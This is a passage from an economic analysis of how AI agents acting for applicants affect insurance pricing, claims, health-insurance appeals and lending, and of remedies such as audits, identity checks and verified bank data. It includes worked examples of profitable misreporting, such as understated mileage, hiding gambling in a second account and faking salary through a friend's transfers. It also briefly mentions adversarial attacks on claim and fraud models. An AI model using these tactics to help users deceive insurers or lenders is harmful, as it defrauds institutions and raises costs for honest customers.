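Insurers that copy each other's models, or buy the same one, therefore lose less to customers who compare quotes, but they also make more of the same mistakes. At a correlation of 0.75, the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 8.7%, so some customers get quotes well below cost from every insurer. An agent can't find these low quotes by comparing insurers, but it might find them by trying different answers on the form.

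*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that one error can enter several insurers' calculations if they all use the same large AI model. Buying from different vendors doesn't prevent this if the vendors run the same model. Insurers may still set different prices, because they combine the model's output with their own data.

### How insurers respond to comparison

If every customer compared ten quotes, insurers could recover their losses by raising all quotes by about 18%, and the average customer would pay 100 again. Comparison saves customers nothing overall in this model because the insurers had no excess profit to give up, but it does affect which customers pay more. If half of customers get two quotes and the other half have agents that get ten, insurers need to raise quotes by about 12%, so people with two quotes pay about 105 and people with agents pay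 about 95.

An insurer that raises its prices alone can lose many customers without much reducing its claims as a share of premiums. The GIRO Working Party simulated four competing insurers, one of which raised its quotes by 10%. That insurer's market share fell from 25% to 8%, but its claims fell only from 78.1% to 75.3% of its premiums, because the customers it kept were mostly those whose risk it had underestimated most.

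A better response may be for insurers to add a larger margin for customers with low estimated costs, because an insurer is most likely to win a customer when its estimate is too low. In the actuaries' model of two equally well-informed insurers with independent errors, each does best if its quote rises by only two-thirds of a unit for each extra unit of estimated cost.

Insurers can also limit the number of quotes an agent gets by staying off comparison sites or blocking agents, but a loose limit has little effect. Cutting the number from ten to five reduces the agent's average discount only from 15.4% to 11.6%. Random price changes might make a decision rule harder to learn, but they would make the winner's curse worse. If every insurer added independent noise of 10% to its quotes, the average discount from comparing ten quotes would rise to 21.8%.

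Insurers that let language models set their prices might also suffer from the winner's curse. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), language models placed sealed bids for items whose value was uncertain but the same for everyone. The winners lost an average of 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven.

### What real quotes show

The British actuaries tested their theory on an imaginary comparison site built from real household insurance quotes. Claims rose from 60% of premiums with one insurer on the site to 67% with two and 97% with 39. For motor insurance, they rose from 90% with one insurer to 123% with 51. By the formula above, these figures imply that household quotes vary by about 18% around their average and motor quotes by about 12%.

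Some of that variation reflects differences in insurers' costs, and some insurers' decisions to cut prices to grow, rather than error. The example also assumes that everyone on the imaginary site takes the cheapest quote. The figures therefore probably overstate the winner's curse.

Adding the 39th household insurer raised the claims ratio by only 0.2 percentage points. An agent would therefore change little for a British driver who already uses a comparison site, but it could change more where people usually get two or three quotes. The home insurer Kin is among the American companies that now let ChatGPT fetch quotes (Recamara, 2026, *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents*).

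Insurers don't necessarily see price comparison as fair competition, even though the money it costs them might be a saving for drivers. Insurance Times' *Advertisers have been the main winners as comparison sites make slim profits* reports a claim by the consultancy Towers Watson that comparison sites cost British motor insurers £1 billion in "unnecessary price competition".

*Competing under Information Heterogeneity* (Cosconati, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of Italian motor insurance, suggests that profit margins matter a great deal. It used 124,428 contracts that new customers in the province of Rome bought between 2013 and 2021. Some insurers' premiums tracked drivers' later claims much more closely than others'. Insurers with less accurate ratings tended to attract riskier drivers but also to have lower costs.

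The researchers then simulated a central bureau that combines all the insurers' risk estimates and gives every insurer the result. Premiums fell by 21.6%, or roughly €100 on the average premium of €478. In the actuaries' model, sharing estimates raises the lowest quote because fewer insurers guess too low. In the Italian model, sharing also removes the best-informed insurers' advantage and lets rivals undercut each other more confidently. Low-risk drivers gained most, but high-risk drivers would gain instead if insurers could use only basic information.

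### Answers that insurers seldom check

Every Italian driver has an official risk class based on past accidents, but about 80% of policyholders are in the best of the 18 classes. Insurers therefore look for other information. Of five large insurers that described their pricing to researchers, some used annual mileage, occupation and detailed postcodes. The driver supplies many of these facts, and the insurer may not check them until there is a claim.

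Misreporting is hard to measure. In 2017 the data company Verisk estimated that American motor insurers lost about $29 billion a year in premiums because of missing or wrong information. It attributed $10.3 billion of this to drivers not listed on the policy and $5.4 billion to understated mileage. Verisk sells services that check applicants' answers, and its figures include honest mistakes.

The best-known academic evidence on the mileage drivers report is unusable because the data were fabricated. A 2012 paper in the journal PNAS reported that drivers declared more miles if they signed an honesty statement at the top of the form instead of the bottom. In 2021 the blog Data Colada exposed the fabrication, and the journal retracted the paper.

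Comparison sites and insurers can keep records of earlier quotes, so they can see when a customer enters 12,000 miles and then 7,000. But the customer may be correcting a mistake or checking how much a shorter commute would save. If honest customers' agents routinely tested many answers, a changed answer would be weaker evidence of dishonesty.

Honest customers bear much of the cost of false answers. Suppose 60 drivers travel short distances and cost $400 a year each to insure, while 40 travel long distances and cost $600 each. If 20 of the long-distance drivers claim low mileage, the average cost of insuring the drivers who declare low mileage rises from $400 to $450. If premiums match average costs, the honest short-distance drivers each pay $50 more, and the dishonest drivers each save $150.

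The risk of losing a claim may not deter them. Suppose a driver has an 8% chance of making a $5,000 claim in a year, and the insurer would discover the false answer and refuse to pay in a quarter of such claims. The expected loss is $100, less than the $150 saving. An agent could make this calculation for its user, unless its developer had designed it to refuse. But the saved conversation might show that the false answer was deliberate.

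Drivers can also hide accidents by paying for the damage themselves. Cosconati and colleagues found that one accident in the past five years is associated with an annual premium that is €74 to €181 higher, depending on the insurer. If the higher premium lasts five years, a driver with the strictest insurer saves money by paying for any damage below €905 herself. If she can switch to the most lenient insurer, that threshold falls to €370. An agent that finds the lenient insurer may therefore give her less reason to hide an accident.

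It might also bring insurers' prices closer together. *Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium* (2026) models two insurers competing for drivers who can hide their losses. As customers become more sensitive to price, both insurers cut their premiums and the gap between them eventually shrinks.

Telematics, which records how someone drives through a phone app or a device in the car, replaces some of these answers with measurements. An agent can enter a lower mileage on a form, but it can't make its user drive less. Jin and Vasserman studied an American insurer's monitoring programme and found that safer drivers were more likely to join, and that drivers became about 30% safer while the insurer monitored them. Because the data come from an unusually safe group of drivers, a pricing model trained on them may work less well for everyone else.

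### When customers know their own risk

An agent can also affect prices without giving the insurer false information, by telling its user how likely they are to make a claim. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed in 1976 how insurers can sort customers who know their own risk by offering them a choice of contracts.

Suppose every customer has $100,000 and might lose $64,000 of it. High-risk customers have a 20% chance of the loss and low-risk customers a 10% chance. Both groups dislike risk, which the example represents by valuing wealth at its square root. Insurers can't tell the two groups apart, and competition leaves them with no profit on either of the two contracts they sell.

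| | Price | Cover | Who buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $12,800 | $64,000 | High-risk customers |
| Partial cover | $1,400 | $14,000 | Low-risk customers |

The cheaper contract offers so little cover that high-risk customers prefer the expensive one. Low-risk customers would buy full cover for $6,400, which is what it would cost to insure them. But high-risk customers would buy it too, so insurers can't offer it at that price.

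Insurers can't keep everyone on a single contract either, because a rival could attract only the low-risk customers by offering slightly less cover at a lower price. The menu also fails if fewer than about 16% of customers are high-risk, because a rival could then offer one contract that both groups preferred. The model then has no equilibrium.

Now suppose half of customers are high-risk, but nobody knows which half. Everyone buys full cover for $9,600. If agents then tell customers their own risk, the menu replaces this contract. Low-risk customers get less cover but still gain, because they pay much less. High-risk customers pay $3,200 more. Before learning their own risk, customers would each have paid about $400 to keep everyone from learning theirs.

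### Why insurers refuse some applicants altogether

In the example above, high-risk customers can still buy full cover at a high price. In 2013, Hendren explained why insurers sometimes refuse to cover a whole group at any price. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of people with a 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% and 100% chance of needing a $100 payout. Each will pay up to 10% more than their expected payout, but never more than $100.

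If nobody knows their own chance, everyone expects a payout of $50 and will pay up to $55, so an insurer can sell policies at $50. If everyone knows, the market unravels as in the earlier insurance example, and the insurer can't break even at any price below $100:

| Price | Who buys | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $11 | Everyone | $50 |
| $11 to $22 | 20% risk and above | $60 |
| $22 to $44 | 40% risk and above | $73 |
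| $44 to $88 | 80% risk and above | $90 |
| Above $88 | 100% risk only | $100 |

Hendren tested this idea on long-term care, disability and life insurance, using surveys that asked older Americans how likely they were to need care, become unable to work or die. He compared people insurers would refuse, such as those who had had a stroke, with people who could buy cover. The answers from people insurers would refuse generally revealed more about their future than insurers could have learned from their records. Hendren estimated that this private knowledge was enough to explain why insurers didn't sell to this group at all.

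An agent that predicts its user's risk could therefore lead insurers to refuse more groups. Genetic testing for Huntington's disease suggests how people respond to an accurate forecast. Oster and co-authors found in 2010 that Americans who carried the gene for the disease were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance. Few agents could forecast risk as accurately as that test, but an agent with access to someone's medical messages, sleep data and shopping could still have information that an insurer doesn't.

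An agent's effect depends on what the insurer knows. *Pretending Ignorance Is Bliss* studies markets in which big data lets insurers estimate a customer's risk better than the customer can. In these markets, an agent that forecasts the customer's risk might only help the customer estimate it as well as the insurer does. The forecast gives the customer no advantage if the insurer has the same data and is allowed to use it. Customers are most likely to gain private knowledge of their risk where the law stops insurers from asking for information that the agent can see.

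In some markets, insurers also can't refuse applicants. Italian law, for example, requires drivers to have liability cover and forbids insurers to reject them, so better information among drivers would instead affect prices and which insurers they choose. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI forecasts have changed who buys insurance in any of these markets.

### False evidence in claims

After an insurer sells a policy, an agent can help its user make a claim. Researchers have worried for some time that claimants could mislead the models that assess claims. In a 2019 article in Science, Finlayson and co-authors warned that changes to an image too small for a doctor to notice could make a medical model misread it. They demonstrated this in the laboratory, not in real claims, but thought insurance would give people a motive to try it, because payments already depend on how doctors describe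 a patient's treatment.

Fraud detectors can have similar weaknesses. In 2021, Cartella and co-authors adapted such attacks to the tabular data that fraud detectors use, and every attack on their test model succeeded. They used financial data, so the result doesn't show how often claimants get past an insurer's detector.

Models that read text can also react to wording. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* cites research in which the accuracy of predictions changed with the wording of the same policyholder data. If an insurer's model does this, an agent could improve a claim's chances by rewording it, without changing any facts. The paper suggests testing for this by rewording claims and checking whether the final estimate changes.

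Edited or generated photographs are a simpler problem, because they can fool people as well as models. The evidence on how common they are comes mostly from insurers:

- Allianz UK said that cases of doctored images and documents rose by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23.
- Aviva said it stopped record levels of claims fraud in 2025 and that fraudsters were using more AI-generated images and documents, according to O'Hanlon (2026), in *Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused*.
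- Executives at a Las Vegas conference said fake claims were outpacing their defences, according to Insurance Business' *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (2026).
- Australian insurers have begun a joint response to doctored photographs and invented paperwork, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026).

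These reports each describe an increase, but they don't show how much fraud there is. An insurer that improves its checks will catch more fraud even if the amount committed stays the same. A 300% rise may also start from a small number.

Better checks can hurt honest customers. Suppose 1% of 100,000 claims include a fake photograph. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine photographs will flag 900 fakes and 1,980 genuine ones, so more than two-thirds of the people it flags are honest. In *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, O'Hanlon (2026) reports that an investigator at a claims firm already worries that genuine footage is being dismissed as AI-generated.

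Small claims may be the most exposed to fraud. If a thorough check costs $50 and the average claim is $300, checking every claim is worthwhile only if more than one in six is fake. An insurer may therefore do best to pay small claims without checking them until fraud becomes quite common. If claimants' agents made fraud common quickly, the insurer would lose money before it noticed.

Agents can also increase payouts without fraud. After a burglary, an agent might search its user's receipts and find one for a stolen camera that she had forgotten to claim for. The insurer owes her the money, but if many customers do this, premiums will have to rise. Cases are harder when an agent suggests a higher value or a more convenient version of events. *Axa's Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud* (Hughes, 2026) reports a warning from a claims director at Axa that AI help could make this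 kind of opportunistic fraud seem normal.

### Appeals against health insurance denials

*How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) describes American health insurers using AI to deny care and patients using it to challenge those denials. Many disputes concern prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it.

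Patients who appeal often win. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg analysis of data that five large insurers had to publish for 2025. The insurers denied more than 10% of standard requests in most of their plans. Patients won about half of their appeals, and nine out of ten in some plans. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives success rates from about 35% in Affordable Care Act plans to over 80% in Medicare Advantage, the privately run plans for older and disabled Americans.

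The research group KFF found that in 2023 Medicare Advantage patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of denied requests, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials. Of every 1,000 denials, about 117 led to an appeal and 96 to a reversal. These rates don't show how many denials were wrong, because people choose whether to appeal, and the 883 denials that nobody appealed might have been mostly right or mostly wrong. Some reversals happen because a doctor sends a missing document, and in those cases the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had.

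Unell cites a survey of more than 4,500 working-age adults in which 21% said they or a family member had a denial in the past year, and about half of those had appealed. That appeal rate is much higher than KFF's, perhaps because people are more likely to remember serious denials. The people surveyed also had private insurance rather than Medicare Advantage.

The same selection problem affects a figure in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm used in decisions about care after a hospital stay. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that a judge ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over documents about the algorithm, and that the plaintiffs allege more than 90% of claim denials were reversed on appeal. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so the 90% figure may come from a small and unusual group.

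AI could help more people appeal insurers' decisions by explaining the process, finding the relevant rules and writing the letter. Unell gives the example of an insurer that insists on an X-ray before an MRI scan. If a Californian regulator has overturned a similar decision, the AI model can use the regulator's reasoning in the patient's letter, so an argument that worked for one patient becomes available to other patients.

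No one has yet measured well how often AI-written appeals succeed. Comparing them with other appeals wouldn't settle it, because people who use AI may be more persistent or have stronger cases. A fairer test would offer AI help to a random selection of patients with new denials and count the reversals among all of them, including those who never appealed. The closest evidence is the work by Shin and colleagues on financial complaints, where clearer writing seemed to make relief more likely.

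AI could increase the number of denials reversed on appeal even as the success rate of appeals falls. If AI led to 300 more appeals for every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, and half of the new appeals succeeded, the success rate would fall from 82% to 59%, but reversals would rise from 96 to 246.

Easier appeals could also make weak denials less profitable. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 treatments that cost $2,000 each, every appeal succeeds, and each one costs the insurer $500 to review. The insurer saves $1.7 million if 12% of patients appeal, but nothing if 80% do. Above that rate, it would do better to approve the treatments at once, unless it could make appeals harder to win or use AI to review them more cheaply.

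## Do identity checks, fees and verified data restore the lost information?

In the earlier mileage example, lying saved a driver $150 a year at an expected cost of $100. The insurer could have removed her incentive to lie by discovering false answers in 37.5% of claims instead of 25%, or by staying at 25% and adding a $2,500 penalty. Checking answers is one of several remedies, which stop different kinds of gaming and burden honest applicants in different ways.

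| Remedy | What it makes harder | What applicants can still do | Main cost to honest applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit with a penalty | Lying | Game the rule truthfully | Wrongful accusations |
| Identity check | Applying under several names | Share results with other real people | Exclusion of those who lack documents |
| Fee or cap | Sending many applications | Polish each application | Fewer chances, especially for poorer people |
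| In-person test | Leaving the work to an agent | Practise for the test | Time and travel |
| Data straight from a bank, employer or sensor | Entering false figures | Arrange real activity to look good | Loss of privacy |

### When an audit deters

Suppose a loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant who doesn't qualify for it, and faking a payslip costs her $100 in time and effort. She gains $900 if the fake works. If the lender catches her, she loses the loan and suffers a penalty worth another $2,000, such as a fraud marker that stops her borrowing elsewhere, which leaves her $3,000 worse off than if the fake had worked. To deter her, the lender must therefore catch at least 30% of fakes ($900 divided by $3,000).

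Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) derive this condition in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* by adding audits to the standard model. It implies that cheaper gaming does much less damage when audits are credible. If an AI agent made the fake payslip for free, the lender would have to catch 33% of fakes instead of 30%. A more convincing forgery would be a bigger problem because it would be less likely to be caught.

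Audits also work better when applicants have an honest way to qualify. If this applicant could get the loan by paying down her card at a cost of $600, faking would save her only $500, and a 17% detection rate would be enough to deter her.

Applicants may respond to an audit by faking something else. In the paper's main example, acceptance is worth 1, and an applicant caught faking loses the acceptance and pays a penalty of 1. Faking an asset figure costs 0.2, faking income costs 0.3 and earning a real credential costs 0.6. If the lender detects 5% of each kind of fake, the expected cost of faking assets is 0.3, so the applicant fakes them. At 40% detection, that cost rises to 1.0 and she earns the credential. But if the lender checked only income, she would fake her assets at a cost of 0.2, however thorough the income checks were.

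A lender that can audit a feature doesn't have to give it less weight, which is what Frankel and Kartik recommend for data that are easy to manipulate. Auditing matters most when a score has a ceiling. In the earlier worked example, everyone could afford a perfect score once gaming cost 1 per unit, and half of those accepted were unqualified. Suppose raising the score required a false statement, and the penalty for being caught was again 1. A detection rate of 50% would then let the lender return to its original cut-off of 0.5. Unqualified applicants would gain nothing by lying, and qualified ones wouldn't have to spend anything.

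Truthful gaming, such as paying a card just before the statement closes, is outside the reach of any audit.

Audits also accuse honest people, so more checking isn't always better. Suppose 800 honest people apply, and the lender flags them a twentieth as often as it flags fakers. If it detects 30% of fakers, it wrongly flags 1.5% of the honest applicants, or 12 people. If a 30% detection rate already deters all the fakers, doubling it wrongly flags another 12 people without deterring anyone else. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that an institution should do the least checking that deters gaming.

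The lender could instead halve the detection rate to 15% and double the loss from getting caught to $6,000. This deters just as well, costs less to run and wrongly flags only six people, but each of them loses twice as much. In the model, a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations runs few checks and chooses the harshest penalty the law allows, while someone who counted that harm would run more checks and set a lower penalty.

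*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that the best audit policy is simple when everyone above a cut-off is accepted, as with many loans, but that a good one is much harder to find when the number of places is fixed, as in most hiring. With a fixed number, whether lying helps an applicant depends on what everyone else reports.

### Knowing who is applying

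Identity checks establish who an applicant is, but not whether she will repay. They can stop people from opening an empty credit file under a new number, as buyers of file segregation schemes did. They also let an institution limit how often each person applies, which is why Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems for the public services most exposed to AI-written requests. But identity checks don't stop real people from pooling what they learn. The 67 people in the earlier example, who worked out a rule by sharing three answers each, would all pass an identity check.

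Proof-of-personhood systems aim to ensure that each person has only one account. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that this idea doesn't transfer easily to AI agents, because an agent's model, operator and declared capabilities make it unique. Someone can also run many agents at once.

Other proposals give the agent its own credentials. In *AgentDID* (2026), an issuer checks claims about an agent, such as that it complies with data protection rules, and signs a credential that other parties can verify. A sample credential records the agent's scores for planning and using tools. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry through which a bank could trace an agent's owner, much as a browser uses certificates to check that a website is genuine.

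Such credentials could make penalties easier to enforce, because the institution would know whom to hold responsible for a false application. But they would reveal nothing about the applicant's income or skills. They also depend on agents following the procedure, and *Toward Web 4.0* cites a test in which agents sometimes agreed to skip authentication.

Applicants need a reason to identify their agents. If a lender blocks every agent that identifies itself, people will prefer agents that pass as human. The insurance marketplaces that opened to personal agents in late 2026 give applicants a reason by providing real quotes to agents that accept their conditions. No published trial appears to have tested whether agent credentials reduce gaming in lending, insurance or hiring.

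### Who gives up when applying gets harder

If AI has made applications too easy, an institution can make them harder again. Schmitz and colleagues studied 84 cases of possible AI-driven surges and found that governments had done this in 14. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some public comments by IP address. A Dutch reform targeted intermediaries more narrowly by stopping firms from collecting fees for certain objections to property valuations.

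A fee can screen out weak applicants. If a job is worth $1,000 to each candidate, someone with a 10% chance of getting it gains $100 on average from applying, and someone with a 1% chance gains $10. A $20 fee deters only the second person. Having an agent send 500 applications would cost $10,000 in fees.

Fees can limit strong candidates who have little money. If each application costs $20 and has a 10% chance of producing an offer, a candidate with $100 can afford five applications and has a 41% chance of getting at least one offer. An equally strong candidate with $600 can afford 30 and has a 96% chance. A cap of ten applications each, instead of a fee, would give them equal chances and still make both choose carefully.

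Requiring applicants to wait instead of pay can still be unfair, even though everyone has the same number of hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that time is worth more to some people than to others, that waiting is harder for people who are disabled or live far from an office, and that rich people can pay someone to wait for them. An agent can wait in an online queue at almost no cost, so a delay deters its user only if it takes up her own time or limits how often she can apply.

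In 1982, Nichols and Zeckhauser suggested that a tedious application could direct benefits to those who need them, because it would put off people whose time is valuable and leave more for everyone else.

But evidence from American disability benefits suggests that making it harder to apply can disproportionately deter people who qualify. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied the closure of Social Security offices, which help people apply. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. If 1,000 people had applied before a closure and 500 had succeeded, 900 would apply afterwards and 420 would succeed. Assuming the closure didn't affect the chances of those who still applied, 80 of the 100 people who gave up would have qualified, compared with half of all applicants. This probably overstates the effect, since some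 people may have failed because they applied without the office's help.

Declines were largest among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions. In an earlier draft, Deshpande and Li (2017) also found large effects among people who had earned little before applying. Crowding at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than the longer journey.

In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that the 1982 argument can reverse if the difficulty lies in understanding the process, because people with less ability to earn find this hardest. AI agents can remove much of that difficulty by explaining the forms. If an institution responds by adding steps that agents can't do, it may shut out the same people again.

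A lender may have less reason than a benefits office to worry that an inconvenient application deters people short of time and money. These people may be riskier borrowers on average, so deterring them could appear to improve the lender's results. But the lender would then be using hardship as a proxy for risk, and would turn away good borrowers who are poor.

Hurdles are also harder to justify when an institution can sort people in another way. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) shows that a government with a flexible tax system should add a hurdle only if it sorts people in the right direction and also makes the tax itself better at telling them apart. Interest rates and insurance premiums might play a similar role to taxes, although the paper doesn't cover them.

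### Asking fewer people for proof

Supervised tests, which some employers now prefer to written applications, take up candidates' time. To reduce this burden, *Screening AI-equipped applicants* suggests hiring people with strong credentials directly and offering some of those just below the cut-off a chance to prove themselves.

For example, an employer with 100 jobs and 1,000 applicants could give everyone a four-hour task, which would take the applicants 4,000 hours in total. It could instead fill 90 jobs from work histories and give the task only to the next 100 applicants, who would compete for the other ten jobs. That would take 400 hours and still give some people with weaker records a chance to be hired.

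The paper models cover letters and take-home assignments, which applicants can improve with AI. It proves that these become less and less useful the more applicants differ in their ability to game them, whatever rule the employer uses. The two-track scheme captures almost all of the small benefit that remains. Private employers may not adopt it, because they don't bear applicants' costs, which in the model can use up nearly all of the job's value.

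The proof assumes that, among people with the same credentials, skill at gaming is unrelated to ability. The hiring experiments suggest this isn't always true, since AI often improves the weakest writing most. Employers can also limit the help candidates get on a supervised test, unlike on a take-home assignment.

### Why silence becomes a bad sign

Institutions can also collect records from banks or payroll systems instead of relying on applicants' own statements. Documents that applicants upload are easier to fake. In Brazil, for example, people have claimed disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

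Even if sharing records is optional, refusing can leave a borrower worse off. Suppose five borrowers submit applications that look the same, but their bank records would show that they merit credit limits of $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000. The lender gives borrowers who share their records the limit they each merit, and gives each of the others the average limit merited by those who refuse.

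| Limits that silent borrowers merit | Offer to silent borrowers | Gain to the best of them from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 to $4,000 | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 to $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 and $2,000 | $1,500 | $500 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

The best borrower shares verified data first, then the next best, until only the weakest withholds it. This is the same unravelling as in the earlier insurance example. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this argument in 1981.

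It works only if borrowers can withhold their records but not falsify them. If anyone could produce records that merited $5,000, everyone would, and the lender would have to go back to pooling borrowers. Borrowers must also know roughly what their records show, or those with better records may not realise that they would gain by sharing them.

Sharing verified data restores the lost information only if it places little burden on borrowers. Suppose each borrower considers the effort or lost privacy as bad as losing $600. The top three still share. The borrower who merits $2,000 would gain only $500 by sharing, so she and the weakest borrower both stay silent, and each gets $1,500.

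The lender must also know that everyone has records to share. Suppose there are two borrowers at each level, and one of each pair has no bank records. The lender can't tell who has no records and who is hiding them. Borrowers with records who merit $3,000 or more share them, and everyone else is offered $2,571. An excellent borrower without records is therefore offered less than the $3,000 she got when nobody could share.

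Finally, the lender must be suspicious enough of applicants who withhold information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which one player could reveal private information to another. As the theory predicts, players usually revealed good news and withheld bad news. But many of the players on the receiving end weren't suspicious enough when nothing was revealed, unless they got repeated feedback.

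A lender that made the same mistake might offer silent borrowers $2,200. The two weakest would then stay silent, although they merit only $1,500 on average. Lenders repeatedly find out who repays, so they will probably learn to be more sceptical. An employer that never finds out how rejected candidates would have performed has less chance to learn.

### When sharing is optional only on paper

Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, argues that this process threatens privacy even when nobody demands information. Once people with clean medical records and high credit scores reveal them, disclosure becomes almost compulsory for everyone else, even though they formally consent to it.

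A law that only banned lenders from demanding bank records wouldn't solve the problem, because the best borrowers would still volunteer them. To stop the unravelling, the law would have to ban lenders from using even volunteered records. In *The Quantified Self* (The Health Care Blog, 2011), Peppet extended the argument to fitness trackers and other sensors, and wondered whether parents might one day have to track themselves to prove they were good parents.

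Open banking lets customers send their account data to other companies. By January 2024, 49 countries had adopted policies to support it, according to *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024). The Philadelphia Fed's *Who Benefits When Banks Must Share Your Data* says the future of the American open banking rule is uncertain because of legal challenges and revisions.

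Nam's *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing* studied 2.3 million people who applied for loans through Auxmoney, a German online lender, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants could choose to share their last four months of bank transactions with the lender. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between those who did and similar applicants who didn't.

| Credit score | Higher chance of approval | Lower interest rate | Lower default rate |
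|---|---|---|---|
| Best group | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Second group | 8.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Third group | 11.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Worst group | 3.8 | 0.6 | Too few loans to tell |

People with the worst scores were about 30% more likely to share data than those with the best. This is consistent with the theory, in which people have a reason to share if they are better risks than their scores suggest. Low scores predicted default less accurately, so more people with low scores had something to gain by correcting them.

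Unravelling was still far from complete. Only 8% of applicants in the main sample shared their data, although the proportion in a wider sample passed 25% by the end. Nam found that refusing to share only modestly reduced people's chances of approval. Older applicants and women were less likely to share, perhaps because they were more concerned about privacy. A larger penalty for not sharing would therefore fall partly on good borrowers in those groups.

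The comparison can't fully separate what the data revealed from differences between people who chose to share it and those who didn't. But Nam got similar results for people who first applied without sharing their data and then applied again with it. Nam also found little sign that the lender used the data to overcharge people. Among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, those who had shared their data defaulted about as often as those who hadn't.

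Evidence from American mortgages is similar. In a preliminary draft of *The Distributional Effects of Data Interoperability*, Nguyen (2025) finds that lenders in a data-sharing network gained applications relative to other lenders and had fewer defaults on the loans they made. An easier application process may have attracted borrowers, and the lenders may also have chosen among them more accurately.

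Better information can still leave borrowers worse off if it weakens competition. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) models a bank and an online lender that each test applicants before making an offer. A lender may win a borrower only because the borrower failed its rival's test, a version of the winner's curse in insurance. This risk is greater for the lender with the less accurate test, so it makes fewer offers, and its rival can charge more.

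If the bank starts with much better data, sharing helps the online lender catch up and lowers rates for good borrowers. But if the online lender also has better software, the same data may put it far ahead. The bank then makes fewer offers, and the online lender gains more market power than the bank had before. Even when sharing is voluntary, all borrowers can end up worse off, because those who share pay more when competition is weaker and those who refuse look like bad risks.

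Most of this harm depends on a single online lender becoming more capable than its competitors, and He et al. find that it disappears if several online lenders have similar abilities. Dosis and Lashkar (2025) also find that full data sharing can reduce welfare, in a model where the bank sorts borrowers by asking for collateral.

### Gaming a verified record

Data taken directly from the source shows what happened, but people can still change their behavior. The Kenyan app recorded what participants did on their phones, and ordinary scoring rules still became less accurate once people knew the formula.

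Borrowers may be able to game bank records in a similar way. A lender quoted by He and colleagues looks for repeated gambling and high-cost loans in applicants' accounts. A borrower with two accounts could gamble from one and share only the other. If the lender sees four months of transactions, she could also wait four months after her last bet before applying. AI agents with access to their users' accounts could plan either tactic, although no published study appears to have measured how often borrowers use them.

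Some of this would be useful to lenders. A person who stops gambling for four months may have become a better borrower, but someone who has only moved the gambling to another account hasn't. Lenders could ask for two years of records from every account, which would make pretending much harder but would exclude people who opened their first account recently.

A borrower could also fake a salary by having a friend send her $3,000 a month for four months and returning it each time from an account the lender can't see. The friend could use the same $3,000 for every payment. Payroll data would expose the trick, but the self-employed have no employer to supply it.
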